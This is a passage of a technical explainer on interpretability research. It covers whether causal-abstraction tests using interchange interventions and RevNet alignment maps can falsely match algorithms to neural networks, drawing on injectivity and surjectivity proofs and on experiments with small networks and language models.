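Theorem 2 applies only to untrained networks and concerns the whole collection of vectors at a layer, one per token. It also assumes exact arithmetic. The activation function inside the MLP doesn't matter, because the argument uses only the last matrix and the residual connection.

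### Injectivity after training

Training adjusts weights toward a goal, and this might in principle lead to a collision. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that it almost never does, even when only the last token's vector is considered.

They treat the distance between two prompts' last-token vectors as a function of the model's weights. If the activation functions are smooth ones such as tanh or GELU, the squared distance is a real-analytic function, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. A single setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different vectors rules out the first case, and they construct one, for instance by making an attention head attend to the first token where the prompts differ. Random initial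 weights therefore give the two prompts different vectors with probability one.

A step of gradient descent is also a real-analytic function from old weights to new ones. Outside a set of volume zero, it can stretch and bend a region of weights but cannot shrink it to zero volume. So after any finite number of steps, the probability of reaching weights that produce a collision is still zero. The proof requires a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and step sizes between 0 and 1. Somebody could still build a collision by hand, most simply by giving two tokens the same embedding.

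Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the result to the last-token vector at every layer, which is closer to what an intervention at a middle layer requires. The proof does not cover infinite sets of prompts. It also does not cover training with clipped gradients or low-precision updates, both of which are common.

Tests on trained models are consistent with the proofs. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from sources such as Wikipedia and GitHub and compared their last-token vectors in about five billion pairs. No two vectors in any model were closer than the collision threshold of 10⁻⁶. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 at the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the last. For two smaller models, they also took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each,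 and compared the results in more than 343 billion pairs per model. They again found no collisions.

They also recovered prompts from hidden states. At each position, their algorithm tries candidate tokens until the resulting state matches the observed one. On GPT-2 Small it reconstructed all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long, without an error. This is stronger evidence than the absence of collisions in a sample, because it shows that a practical procedure can use the information in the states, though this procedure has access to the model's weights and to the states at every position.

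### Injectivity on recombined states

These results concern hidden states that come from prompts. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) states that language models are not injective on arbitrary vectors but are invertible on real inputs. A recombined state is usually one of these arbitrary vectors.

The main text of the 2025 paper by Sutter and colleagues assumes that the map from inputs to a layer is injective. This is enough if all the algorithm's variables belong to one layer, as in most experiments. If they are spread over several layers, the induction also needs injectivity on recombined states, as explained above. The proof of Theorem 2 in the appendix comes closer to this, since it shows that each layer's function is injective on any fixed countable set of hidden states.

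Theorem 2 assumes a fixed set, chosen before the layer's weights are drawn. The main construction involves choosing the recombined states afterwards, because the choice depends on which states lead to which outputs, so the theorem does not directly apply. This gap can be repaired in most cases. Each recombined state can go anywhere in a small ball, and a continuous function maps a ball either to a single point or to uncountably many. Unless the later layers are constant on the ball, one can therefore pick a state whose image at the last hidden layer differs from all those already in use. States that differ at the last hidden layer also differ at every earlier layer.

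### Rounding and ReLU layers

Rounding can merge states that exact arithmetic would keep apart. Von Strauss gives a simple condition under which it does not. If m is the smallest distance between any two states in a set and d is the number of coordinates, rounding every coordinate to a grid with spacing δ causes no collisions as long as

$$\delta < \frac{m}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates per token. At its first layer, where the smallest distance is 0.001, the condition guarantees safety for grid spacings below about 0.000016. Coarser grids may also be safe, since the condition is based on the worst case.

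In practice, different inputs often do produce different activations. Using LLaMA-3 and Qwen models and about 100,000 texts, von Strauss found no collisions at the models' normal precision or after rounding the activations to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits produced a small number of collisions, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 bits instead and found none. The two results are consistent because coarse weights can still produce finely graded activations, whereas rounding the activations directly limits how many values they can take.

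Small networks without residual connections are a harder case, especially if they use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Two hidden states that differ only in their negative entries become identical after ReLU is applied. With a continuous range of inputs, such pairs exist whenever some neuron is negative on a whole region, so strict injectivity fails. A random sample would almost never contain such a pair, because the two states must match exactly on every positive entry, unless they have none. Sutter and colleagues found no collisions among 1,280,000 sampled inputs to their small trained network. Collisions this rare would hardly affect a score computed from sampled interventions.

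### Reaching every output

The third assumption, output-surjectivity, ensures that there are hidden states with the right outputs to which recombined states can be mapped. If no hidden state at a layer leads to a particular output, every intervention for which the algorithm gives that output fails.

A network that solves its task already satisfies most of this assumption, because if y is the correct answer to some input, that input's hidden state at each layer leads to y. Apart from ties for first place, the assumption adds a requirement only for outputs that the algorithm produces under interventions but never on ordinary inputs. It matters more for networks that fail the task, which may never give some of the answers without intervention.

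A language model could have unreachable outputs because of the softmax bottleneck. The model's last step scores each token by taking the inner product of a hidden vector with that token's weight vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because there are far more tokens than coordinates in the hidden vector, some token's weight vector may be a weighted average of other tokens' weight vectors. Its score is then the same weighted average of their scores, which can't exceed the highest of them, so that token can never be the single most probable one, whatever the hidden vector is.

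Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 150 public models for unreachable tokens, meaning tokens that no hidden vector can give the highest score. For each token, they first tried to find a hidden vector that gives it the highest score. When this failed, they used linear programming to determine whether one exists. They found unreachable tokens, all rare and noisy, in 13 of the 143 translation models and in none of the seven language models.

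This result concerns only the last step, whereas the theorem needs each output to be reachable from every layer. Work on a different problem helps here. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, asked whether some input can make a model produce any given output, including a harmful one. They proved that a block of the form x + f(LN(x)), where LN is LayerNorm and f is any continuous function, can produce every vector. To reach a target y, one has to solve

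$$x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

LayerNorm keeps its output within bounds, so the right-hand side stays within bounds too, and it maps some large ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous function that does this has a point that it leaves where it is, and that point solves the equation. (Implementations add a small constant to LayerNorm's denominator, which makes it continuous everywhere.)

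Most transformer blocks have this form, so for any vector after the last block, every layer has some state that leads to it. GPT-2 and similar models then apply one more normalisation before computing the scores, which restricts the vector again, so the two results together don't quite give a guarantee. Jiang and Haghtalab also show that MLPs with ReLU or GELU and no residual connection are not almost always surjective. This hardly matters for the equality task, which has only two outputs, because a network that solves the task produces both.

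### Room for the algorithm's variables

The fourth assumption is the only one that excludes algorithms because of their structure. Each step in a chain of variables needs its own layer, so a network with 32 layers cannot fit a chain of 100 steps. Width is rarely a problem, because a layer of a language model has hundreds or thousands of coordinates per token, while the algorithms that researchers test usually have one to three variables. The assumption therefore rules out very few of the hypotheses that anyone would propose for a large model.

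### Networks that fail the task

Sutter and colleagues assume that the network solves the task because they see little point in evaluating one that does not. They add that an algorithm for a task cannot be an abstraction of a network that fails it. This is correct under the exact definition, because it includes the case of no intervention, but the assumption matters very little for an accuracy score.

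The assumption constrains only the unintervened states, which are the diagonal entries in the tables above. For example, a network might output 1 for all four inputs of the XOR example, which gives it an ordinary accuracy of 50%. If it still has a different hidden state for each input, and some other hidden state yields 0, then the 12 off-diagonal entries in the table of 16 interventions remain free, and an alignment map can match all of them. On the diagonal, the network is right for 01 and 10 and wrong for 00 and 11, so IIA is 14 out of 16, or 87.5%.

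The same count works for any finite number of inputs. Let n be the number of inputs and a the share that the network answers correctly. If the experimenter draws base and source uniformly and independently, they are the same input with probability 1/n. All other pairs give recombined states. Some alignment map therefore reaches

$$\text{IIA} = 1 - \frac{1-a}{n} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

This follows from the construction, but Sutter and colleagues don't state it as a theorem. It needs the other assumptions, including output-surjectivity, which no longer holds automatically. For the 81 inputs of the small equality task, a network that got every answer wrong could still reach 98.8%. If an intervention replaces two variables from two independent sources, only one combination in n² is unintervened, and the bound rises to 1 − 1/n². With realistic numbers of prompts, the difference from 100% is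 too small to measure.

A model that cannot do the task can thus have near-perfect IIA without contradicting the theorem, although the theorem does not formally cover this case. The alignment map can send recombined states to hidden states from which the model gives correct answers that it never gives without interventions. An experimenter who also reports accuracy without interventions would notice that the model fails the task despite its high IIA.

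### Discontinuous maps and trainable ones

Even if all five assumptions hold, the proof's alignment map may be unlike anything a researcher could train. It can number hidden states in any order, so two nearly identical states can get latent variables that are far apart. But a RevNet and its inverse are continuous as long as the small networks F and G inside it are, so the RevNet maps sufficiently close hidden states to close latent variables.

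With finitely many inputs, a smooth map can still reproduce the whole lookup table. Two RevNet layers can send any finite set of distinct points (aᵢ, bᵢ) to any distinct points (cᵢ, dᵢ), provided F and G can take arbitrary values at finitely many points.

1. Choose the second layer's G so that the values rᵢ = dᵢ − G(cᵢ) all differ. This is possible because two end points with the same c have different values of d.
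2. In the first layer, let F shift the first halves until they all differ. Then let G move each second half to rᵢ.
3. In the second layer, let F move each first half to cᵢ, which it can do because the rᵢ all differ. Adding G(cᵢ) then turns rᵢ into dᵢ.

F and G must be large enough to memorise values for every point in the table, which is a demanding requirement for any network much bigger than the XOR network.

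*Coupling-based Invertible Neural Networks Are Universal Diffeomorphism Approximators* (2020) proves more generally that invertible networks built from affine coupling layers can approximate a broad class of diffeomorphisms, which are smooth invertible maps with smooth inverses. In *Universal approximation property of invertible neural networks* (2022), Ishikawa, Teshima and colleagues developed a general framework for such proofs and also applied it to neural ordinary differential equations, which transform a vector gradually instead of layer by layer. For a finite table, a close enough approximation gives the same answers as the exact map.

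These theorems do not transfer directly to the RevNets that Sutter and colleagues trained as alignment maps. An affine coupling layer multiplies one half of the vector by factors computed from the other half and then adds a term. A RevNet layer only adds, which preserves volume, so no RevNet can approximate a map that doubles all lengths. *Universality of parametric Coupling Flows over parametric diffeomorphisms* (2022) approximates both a map and its derivatives, but it adds an extra coordinate filled with zeros. An alignment map has no room for that coordinate because it must have exactly as many latent variables as the layer has neurons.

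With infinitely many inputs, continuity becomes a restriction. If the hidden states of a sequence of base inputs approach some point, then under a continuous map with a continuous inverse, their recombinations with a fixed source also approach a single point. The network's answer must then eventually stop changing along the sequence, unless the point that the recombinations approach lies exactly on a border between two outputs. Such a map would usually fail to match an algorithm whose answers keep alternating along the sequence, whereas the proof's map can match any pattern of answers.

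For finite sets of prompts, this restriction becomes in practice a matter of how steep the map must be. If two prompts have hidden states 0.001 apart and the algorithm treats them differently, the alignment map or its inverse may have to magnify that gap enormously. Like Theorem 1, the approximation theorems prove only that a map exists, not that training would find it.

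## Small networks that compare pairs of vectors

Sutter and colleagues repeated a 2023 experiment by Geiger and colleagues on the equality task, in which the answer is true if both pairs of objects match or neither does. They tried RevNets as well as linear maps to see which alignment maps gradient descent can find.

### The networks, algorithms and maps

Each input contains four objects, and each object is a vector of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, so an input has 16 numbers. The network is a multilayer perceptron with three hidden layers of 16 neurons each. After training on 1,048,576 examples, it answered more than 99% of new examples correctly.

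Two vectors drawn at random are practically never equal, so the equal pairs in the data are copies. Two independent vectors lie within 0.1 of each other in all four coordinates only about once in 770 draws. RevNets can't compute exact equality because they are continuous, but since unequal vectors are rarely this close, a RevNet that treats very close vectors as equal will seldom be wrong.

Sutter and colleagues tested all three algorithms introduced earlier: two-equalities, left-equality (whose only variable is v₁) and copying. They used 1,280,000 training interventions and 10,000 test interventions for each. The maps were the identity, an orthogonal matrix, and a RevNet with ten layers and a hidden width of 16. They assigned one, two or eight latent variables to each high-level variable and repeated every search with ten random seeds.

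Assigning eight latent variables to each equality uses all 16, although the theorem's fourth assumption requires a spare one to preserve the base. The lack of a spare does no harm here, because the final answer of the two-equalities algorithm depends only on v₁ and v₂. If an intervention replaces both, the base no longer matters.

### Where linear maps fail

Geiger and colleagues obtained these IIA scores in 2023 with orthogonal maps, 16 neurons per layer and eight latent variables per high-level variable. Each score is the best of three runs, measured on training interventions.

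| Algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equalities | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Left equality | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Copy of x₁ | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

A search through groups of individual neurons scored only 0.60 for the two-equalities algorithm in layer 1. The researchers also trained a second rotation inside the left-equality subspace to test whether part of that subspace carried x₁ itself. This rotation scored 0.51, and they concluded that the network encodes an abstract relation instead of merely storing the objects.

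The orthogonal maps of Sutter and colleagues gave a similar pattern, but the large fall came in the third layer. A difference in definitions may explain this. The 2023 study defined a layer's hidden state as the vector after ReLU, whereas Sutter and colleagues define it as the vector before ReLU. Their third layer is therefore a linear function of the second layer as defined in the earlier study.

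Linear maps must fail in the last hidden layer. After this layer, the network only computes a weighted sum of the activations and answers "true" if the sum exceeds a threshold. Swapping v₁ with a linear map replaces part of the base's state with part of the source's. The new sum minus the threshold is therefore p + q, where p depends only on the base and q only on the source.

Take one base whose second pair matches (T) and one whose second pair does not (F), and two sources that differ in the same way in their first pair. The algorithm's answers require

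$$
\begin{aligned}
p_T + q_T &> 0, & p_F + q_F &> 0,\\
p_T + q_F &< 0, & p_F + q_T &< 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

If all four interventions succeeded, the two sums in the first row would have a positive total and the two in the second row a negative total. But both totals equal p_T + p_F + q_T + q_F, so at least one intervention must fail. The same argument applies to interventions that replace both variables. If matches and mismatches are equally common and independent, no linear map can exceed 75% accuracy in this layer, whatever the network's weights are.

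The score drops further to 50% if the layer contains only the final answer. A swap then leaves the network with the base's answer or a source's answer, and each agrees with the algorithm half the time. Scores near 50% in the last layer would therefore be expected if the network had finished comparing the equalities by then and kept little else in a form that a linear map can use.

### RevNets match the algorithm in every layer

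With the ten-layer RevNet, IIA no longer falls in the third layer. It is close to 100% in all three layers for both the two-equalities and the left-equality algorithm, on test interventions not used in training.

When the alignment map is applied to the third layer, the rest of the network is only a weighted sum, which cannot compare the two equalities. The inverse of the alignment map must therefore compare them, as in the earlier toy network whose second neuron held the product u₁u₂.

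The choice of map therefore changes where v₁ and v₂ seem to be available. With linear maps, they seem to be available early in the network but not near its end. With RevNets, they seem to be available everywhere, so the scores don't indicate where the network computes or uses them. Sutter and colleagues note that many insights from linear maps don't carry over to more powerful ones.

They also measured how the score depends on the map's size, using single-layer RevNets. In layer 1 of the trained network, mean IIA for the two-equalities algorithm rose as they widened the RevNet from 1 to 16 and as they swapped more latent variables. The number of latent variables matters for orthogonal maps too. In the 2023 results for layer 1, one latent variable per equality gave 0.88, two gave 0.97 and eight gave 1.00.

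### The same maps on an untrained network

Sutter and colleagues then repeated the search at successive points in the network's training, beginning with random weights. For the two-equalities algorithm in layer 1, they compared an orthogonal map with RevNets of one, five and ten layers, and with a wider ten-layer RevNet. The wider RevNet reached more than 80% IIA in the best of five runs before the network had learned anything. Chance is about 50%.

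An untrained network has not learned to compute either equality. Its first layer contains a random linear mixture of the 16 input numbers. This preserves the information needed to tell whether two objects match, but the RevNet has to compute whether they match. After the swap, the RevNet's inverse must also produce a hidden state that the random later layers map to the required answer.

The simpler maps scored higher as training went on. A map needs less flexibility once the network computes the equalities itself, so a simple map's score is a much better measure of what the network has learned than the strongest map's score. In untrained networks, later layers were easier to align than earlier ones, perhaps because fewer random layers remain between the swapped state and the output.

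In 2023, Geiger and colleagues also tried orthogonal maps on random networks. IIA was no better than chance in small networks, but it rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. They took this as a check that their method "cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure". With a RevNet instead of an orthogonal map, 16 neurons per layer are enough for a score well above chance.

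### The copying algorithm

Only the copying algorithm did not fit the fully trained network, staying near 50% with all three kinds of map, including the RevNet. This algorithm solves the task, so by the theorem's reasoning it should fit as well as the others.

It requires more of the map. If the copied variable comes from a source, the algorithm compares the source's first object with the base's second, so the latent variables must carry four real numbers instead of one truth value. A hidden state that recorded only the two equalities would not show whether those two objects match. If matches and mismatches are equally common, the network could then do no better than chance.

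Sutter and colleagues looked for the reason in three follow-up experiments. They first measured IIA on the training interventions, because Theorem 1 does not guarantee that a map will work on new data. The RevNet still reached no more than 0.55 when trained on all 1,280,000 interventions, but it reached more than 0.99 when trained on only 1,000. The training procedure can therefore fit the algorithm's answers when there are few of them.

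By a rough count, the map could easily memorise 1,000 yes-or-no answers but not 1,280,000 unrelated ones. If each of the small networks inside the RevNet has one hidden layer of 16 units, the whole map has about 5,600 parameters, which hold about 180,000 bits in 32-bit precision. The map can therefore fit all 1,280,000 answers only by using a rule that links them.

Next, they checked whether the network had discarded the identity of x₁. They found no collisions with any of the ten random seeds they tried, so a violation of the theorem's second assumption does not explain the failure.

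Finally, they measured how far apart the hidden states are. For each seed, they compared all the samples with a random subset of 10,000 and recorded the smallest distance. The table gives averages over the ten seeds.

| | Both equalities the same | At least one equality different | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.085 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Layer 1 | 0.00057 | 0.011 | 0.024 |
| Layer 2 | 0.00045 | 0.012 | 0.032 |
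| Layer 3 | 0.00033 | 0.015 | 0.089 |

The closest states always share the values of both equalities. This is partly due to the data, since an input with two equal pairs has eight free numbers instead of 16, so such inputs are closer together from the start. But the ratio of the second column to the first grows from about 2 at the input to 19 in layer 1 and 45 in layer 3. The individual distances vary a lot between seeds. In layer 1, for example, the standard deviation of the smallest distance is 0.00045, almost as large as the average.

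A network that detects equality by subtraction would produce this pattern. If its weights for x₁ and x₂ are nearly opposite, any two equal objects almost cancel. A small residue of x₁ remains, which distinguishes the states without affecting the answer.

This also helps explain why the two-equalities algorithm is so much easier. Its map can treat all states with the same two truth values alike, so it needs a rule for only four groups, which the network already separates. Such a rule would also work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues observe that their learned maps generalise to unseen test data, unlike the overfitted map in the proof, and leave the reason as an open question.

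For the copying algorithm, they infer that the RevNet probably lacks the capacity to fit the very complicated function in the proof. They argue that separating states that share both truth values is hard for a RevNet. They also found that some alignment with the copying algorithm appeared during the first half of the network's training, especially in layer 3, and faded in the second half. It may have faded because the network gradually suppressed unneeded details of the objects.

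### Maps that exist but that training misses

Capacity is a less convincing explanation in layer 1, where a much simpler map than the proof's will do. As Sutter and colleagues define the network, this layer's hidden state is h = Wx, where W is a 16-by-16 matrix, and ReLU comes only afterwards. Unless W is exactly singular, its inverse recovers the entire input from h. One can then choose these latent variables:

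$$\text{swapped: } (x_1,\; x_3) \qquad\qquad \text{kept: } (x_2,\; x_3 - x_4)$$

Let s stand for the source's objects and b for the base's. After the swap, the hidden state is exactly the one that the network would have for the input

$$(s_1,\; b_2,\; s_3,\; s_3 - b_3 + b_4)$$

The last two objects are equal if and only if b₃ equals b₄. The correct output for this input therefore matches the copying algorithm's output under the intervention, and the network is correct on more than 99% of ordinary inputs. The fourth object can fall outside the usual range when b₃ and b₄ differ, which might reduce accuracy somewhat. Apart from that, this map should score nearly 100%, including on new interventions.

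The map is linear but in general not orthogonal, so the linear maps in the experiment could not express it. A RevNet can. The result of an intervention stays the same if one mixes the eight swapped latent variables among themselves in any invertible way, and the same holds for the eight kept ones. With this freedom, almost every invertible matrix reduces to the form

$$a' = a + Ub, \qquad b' = b + La'$$

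where U and L are 8-by-8 matrices. This is a single RevNet layer in which F and G are linear, and the experiment's RevNet had ten layers.

In layer 1, then, the main obstacle is probably that gradient descent does not find the map. The smallest distance between states shrinks about 150-fold from the input to layer 1, so the map has to magnify some tiny differences at least that much before it can recover x₁. A RevNet that does not yet magnify them gets very little signal about which way to adjust its weights. Starting training from the map above would test this explanation. In layers 2 and 3, ReLU has already acted on the state and there is no such simple formula, so limited capacity may well be the obstacle there.

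Training can also miss a good map even when maps are limited to rotations. In the 2023 table, the two-equalities algorithm scores 1.00 in layer 1, while the left-equality algorithm scores 0.90, the best of three training runs. Replacing v₁ has the same effect in both algorithms, and the two-equalities test includes interventions that replace v₁ alone, so the rotation that scored 1.00 should do almost as well on the left-equality algorithm.

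The IIA of a trained map is therefore a lower bound on what the best map of the same kind could reach. A low score may mean that no good map of that kind exists, or that training failed to find one. For the copying algorithm, a score of 50% is weak evidence that the network does not implement it under the unrestricted definition. In layer 1, the simple linear map above is strong evidence that it does. That map relies only on the layer still containing the whole input, so it would work equally well for any network that solves the task and has an invertible linear first layer.

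## Networks trained to use a known algorithm

Nobody knows which algorithm the equality network learned, so nobody can be certain which of its high scores were misleading. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues removed this uncertainty by training networks to use an algorithm the researchers had chosen. They then tested each network for that algorithm and for a rival. A reliable test should detect only the algorithm the network was trained to use.

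### Two ways to compute the same answer

The task has six objects, each again a vector of four numbers. Let p mean that the first two are equal, q that the middle two are equal, and r that the last two are equal. The answer is "(p and q) or (q and r)". By the distributive law of logic, this is the same as "q and (p or r)". Each formula gives an algorithm with two high-level variables:

$$
\begin{aligned}
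\text{And-Or-And:}\quad & v_1 = p \wedge q, & v_2 &= q \wedge r, & y &= v_1 \vee v_2\\
\text{And-Or:}\quad & w_1 = q, & w_2 &= p \vee r, & y &= w_1 \wedge w_2
\end{aligned}
$$

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". The algorithms agree on every ordinary input but not under interventions. Take a base in which only the first pair matches and a source in which only the middle pair matches:

| | p, q, r | v₁, v₂ | w₁, w₂ | Answer |
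|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | true, false, false | false, false | false, true | false |
| Source | false, true, false | false, false | true, false | false |

If And-Or runs on the base input with w₁ taken from the source input, both of its variables are true and the answer becomes true. And-Or-And cannot produce that answer from these inputs, because v₁ and v₂ are false for both inputs.

A swap can also change And-Or-And's answer without changing And-Or's. If the first two pairs match in the base and the last two in the source, w₁ and w₂ are true in both inputs, so no swap changes And-Or's answer. But v₁ is true only in the base and v₂ only in the source, so taking v₁ from the source makes And-Or-And's answer false. In general, And-Or-And treats all inputs with the answer "false" alike and divides those with the answer "true" into three groups, while And-Or divides the "false" inputs into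 three groups and treats the "true" ones alike.

### Training the network instead of the map

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the training method, called interchange intervention training. It uses the same kind of examples and loss as distributed alignment search, but the gradient adjusts the network's weights instead of the map, which stays fixed and usually just assigns particular neurons to each variable. The recombined state depends on both the base run and the source run, so the gradient flows back through both.

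The researchers' smallest example is a network that computes "a and b" from two bits. Its hidden neurons hold 0.45a + 0.05b and 0.05a + 0.5b, and it outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1. It answers all four inputs correctly. The algorithm has one variable for each bit, and the researchers assign the first neuron to a and the second to b. Let the base be (false, true) and the source (true, false). If a is taken from the source, the algorithm's answer is true. Taking the first neuron's value from the source leaves the network's neurons at 0.45 and 0.5, which add up to 0.95, so it outputs "false". Six of the 32 interventions fail like this, so IIA is 81.25%.

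A single gradient step on this intervention raises the two large weights to about 0.50 and 0.55, lowers the threshold to about 0.95, and slightly increases the weight of each neuron in the sum. All 32 interventions now succeed, even though the first neuron still contains 0.05b, a trace of the other bit.

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero over all pairs of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under the chosen assignment, but the proof does not rule out other algorithms under other assignments. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built *InterpBench*, a collection of 86 small transformers with known algorithms, to test interpretability methods. They point out that Geiger and colleagues' training never intervenes on parts of the network that belong to no variable, so those parts may still affect the output. Their stricter version also swaps the activations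 of these parts and penalises the network if its output changes.

This second gap hardly matters in the distributive law experiment. The network has three hidden layers of 24 neurons, and Sutter and colleagues assigned 12 neurons of the second layer to each of the two variables, leaving none over. A quarter of the training examples had no intervention, a quarter had the first variable replaced, a quarter the second, and a quarter both. They trained some networks on And-Or-And and others on And-Or. All the networks answered more than 99.9% of ordinary inputs correctly.

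### The rival algorithm passes too

The researchers then froze each network and searched for both algorithms with the identity map, orthogonal maps and ten-layer RevNets. These are the approximate IIA scores in the second layer:

| Network trained on | Map | And-Or-And | And-Or |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | Identity or orthogonal | near 1 | 0.75 |
| And-Or-And | RevNet | near 1 | near 1 |
| And-Or | Identity or orthogonal | 0.65 | near 1 |
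| And-Or | RevNet | 1 | 1 |

By design, the algorithm's answer differed from its answer to the base input in half of the test interventions, so a swap that had no effect would score about 50%. The rival algorithms scored above that even with the simple maps, but those maps still identified the right algorithm in both kinds of network. With RevNets, the difference between the right algorithm's score and its rivals' scores almost disappeared in the networks trained on And-Or-And and disappeared completely in those trained on And-Or.

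The intervention in the first table shows what the RevNet must do to get such a score. In a network trained on And-Or-And, v₁ and v₂ are false for both the base and the source, and the later layers have learned to output "false" for any mixture of their two groups of neurons. But And-Or requires "true". The RevNet must detect some remaining difference between the two hidden states that the later layers do not use, and determine from it that q is true in one input and "p or r" is true in the other. Its inverse must then produce a hidden state that leads to "true".

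The near-perfect score implies that such differences are still present in the second layer. If the layer had kept only v₁ and v₂, the two inputs would have had the same hidden state, and no map could have passed this intervention. The training doesn't require the layer to discard anything, and in the smaller example it also left the trace of b.

Unlike a RevNet, an orthogonal map can't magnify small differences between hidden states. Swapping latent variables under an orthogonal map moves the base's hidden state by no more than its distance from the source's. If training has brought the two states close together, the swap can't move the base's state far enough to change the answer.

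The researchers trained each network on the interventions of only one algorithm, and the other algorithm passes fully only when a RevNet does additional computation. A defender of the unrestricted definition could reply that the networks implement both algorithms, since both pass. But if "implements" covers both cases equally, experimenters cannot tell from a perfect score which algorithm a network was trained to use.

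The experiment is weaker evidence in favour of linear maps. The training assigned each variable to its own neurons, which is exactly the arrangement the identity map assumes, and an orthogonal map can find the variables there too. If the researchers had trained the network with a fixed non-linear map instead, linear maps might well have missed the right algorithm. *Parasite Features* documents that linear maps can also find spurious features.

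### Networks trained only on the answers

Sutter and colleagues also trained networks on the task without interventions. These networks reached 100% accuracy, but nobody knows which algorithm they use, if either. With orthogonal maps, And-Or scored higher than And-Or-And, especially in later layers, where And-Or-And's score fell towards 0.5. With ten-layer RevNets, both algorithms scored almost perfectly in every layer. RevNet scores also often exceeded 0.8 on networks with random weights, much as in the equality task.

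Smaller RevNets gave higher scores to the other algorithm, And-Or-And. With a single layer and a hidden width of only 4, they matched it almost perfectly. And-Or never reached a perfect score in the second layer with a single-layer RevNet of any width tested.

They offer a hypothesis, which they say needs further work, based on how the scores changed during training. In the last two layers, And-Or-And's score under simple maps first rose and then fell, while its score under RevNets stayed near perfect. The network may therefore have implemented And-Or-And in a simple form at first and later in a non-linear form that only RevNets can detect. They also suggest that And-Or may not be a true abstraction of the network.

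The same result could also arise because the two algorithms need different information. A map for And-Or has to distinguish among inputs for which the answer is "false", whereas a map for And-Or-And has to distinguish among inputs for which it is "true". If the second layer preserves differences among the "false" inputs only weakly, a small RevNet will do worse on And-Or whichever algorithm the network uses. Running the single-layer RevNets on the networks trained to use a known algorithm would help decide between these explanations.

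### Several explanations without non-linear maps

A network can match several algorithms even when the test uses no RevNet or other learned map. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues studied networks small enough to enumerate the candidate explanations. Each network had two inputs and two hidden layers of equal size, with 2 to 5 neurons per layer, and learned one or more logic gates such as AND or XOR. The researchers assigned each high-level variable to a group of neurons and specified which activations counted as 0 and which as 1. They counted the assignments with an IIA of exactly 100%.

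Their main example is a network with k = 3 that computes XOR. They tested two algorithms by hand:

$$
\neg(a \wedge b) \wedge (a \vee b) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (\neg a \wedge b) \vee (a \wedge \neg b)
$$

where ¬ means "not". They found 159 perfect assignments, including some for each algorithm. The two algorithms can disagree under interventions. With base 10 and source 01, both intermediate variables of the first algorithm are 1 in both inputs, so its answer stays 1 after any swap. Borrowing the second algorithm's "a and not b" changes the answer to 0. Both can still fit the network because their variables belong to different neurons, so the experimenter makes a different swap in each case.

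They also searched in the opposite order, first finding circuits, the parts of the network that compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed, and then interpreting them. They found 85 circuits in the same network. Each had an average of 535.8 consistent ways to label its neurons as logic gates, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

For another XOR network of the same size, they tested 56 formulas for XOR. Four had perfect assignments, 12 in total, all using single neurons. This count overstates the disagreement, because the first two formulas, ¬(a ∧ b) ∧ (a ∨ b) and ¬((a ∧ b) ∨ ¬(a ∨ b)), differ only in whether they store each intermediate value or its negation, and their assignments use the same neurons. The other two are related in the same way and only add a redundant step to the first pair. The test excluded the remaining 52 formulas.

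The 159 assignments are also far from typical. Across networks with k = 3 that learned a single gate, Méloux and colleagues found an average of 2.7 algorithms and 9.9 perfect assignments per network, but fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one. Among networks with at least one assignment, the median number rose from 8 to 3,700 as k rose from 2 to 5. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates a network learned at once rose from one to four. They also found multiple explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a gate.

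This ambiguity has a different source from the one in the theorem. The experimenter copies activations directly from one run to another, so no alignment map adds computation. Small networks often contain several groups of neurons that can each play the same role. The test also uses only 16 pairs of base and source inputs for each variable.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) separates two reasons why several explanations may fit equally well. One is underspecification, where the method allows more candidate explanations than the data can distinguish. Restricting the candidates is the remedy. The other is overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient for the behaviour, and the remedy is to make more targeted interventions. The paper associates interchange interventions mainly with overdetermination. That fits the small Boolean networks, where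 the researchers had already ruled out complicated maps. The distributive law results look more like underspecification, because restricting the maps to orthogonal ones was enough to distinguish the algorithm the network was trained to use from its rival.

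## Language models with trained and random weights

The experiments described so far used networks with at most 24 neurons in a layer. Sutter and colleagues also searched for alignment maps in language models with up to 410 million parameters. Their RevNets reached 100% IIA on models with random weights, but a follow-up test on the largest model suggests that this result depended on the alignment map having seen the same names in training.

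### The task and its one-variable algorithm

In indirect object identification, a model reads a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue it with "Juana". Kevin Wang and colleagues made the task well known in 2023, when they traced how GPT-2 Small predicts the name. Sutter and colleagues took their sentences from a public dataset by Brian Muhia. They count only the first tokens of the two names as possible outputs, so random guessing scores about 50%.

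The text introduces two names, A and B, in that order. It then repeats the giver's name, and the model has to supply the recipient's. With the answer included, the four names run ABAB if A is the giver and ABBA if B is. The algorithm has one high-level variable, which records whether the order is ABAB or ABBA. The last step uses this variable to choose between the two names in the text.

An interchange intervention borrows the order from a source text and keeps the names of the base text:

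| | Names introduced | Giver | Order | Answer |
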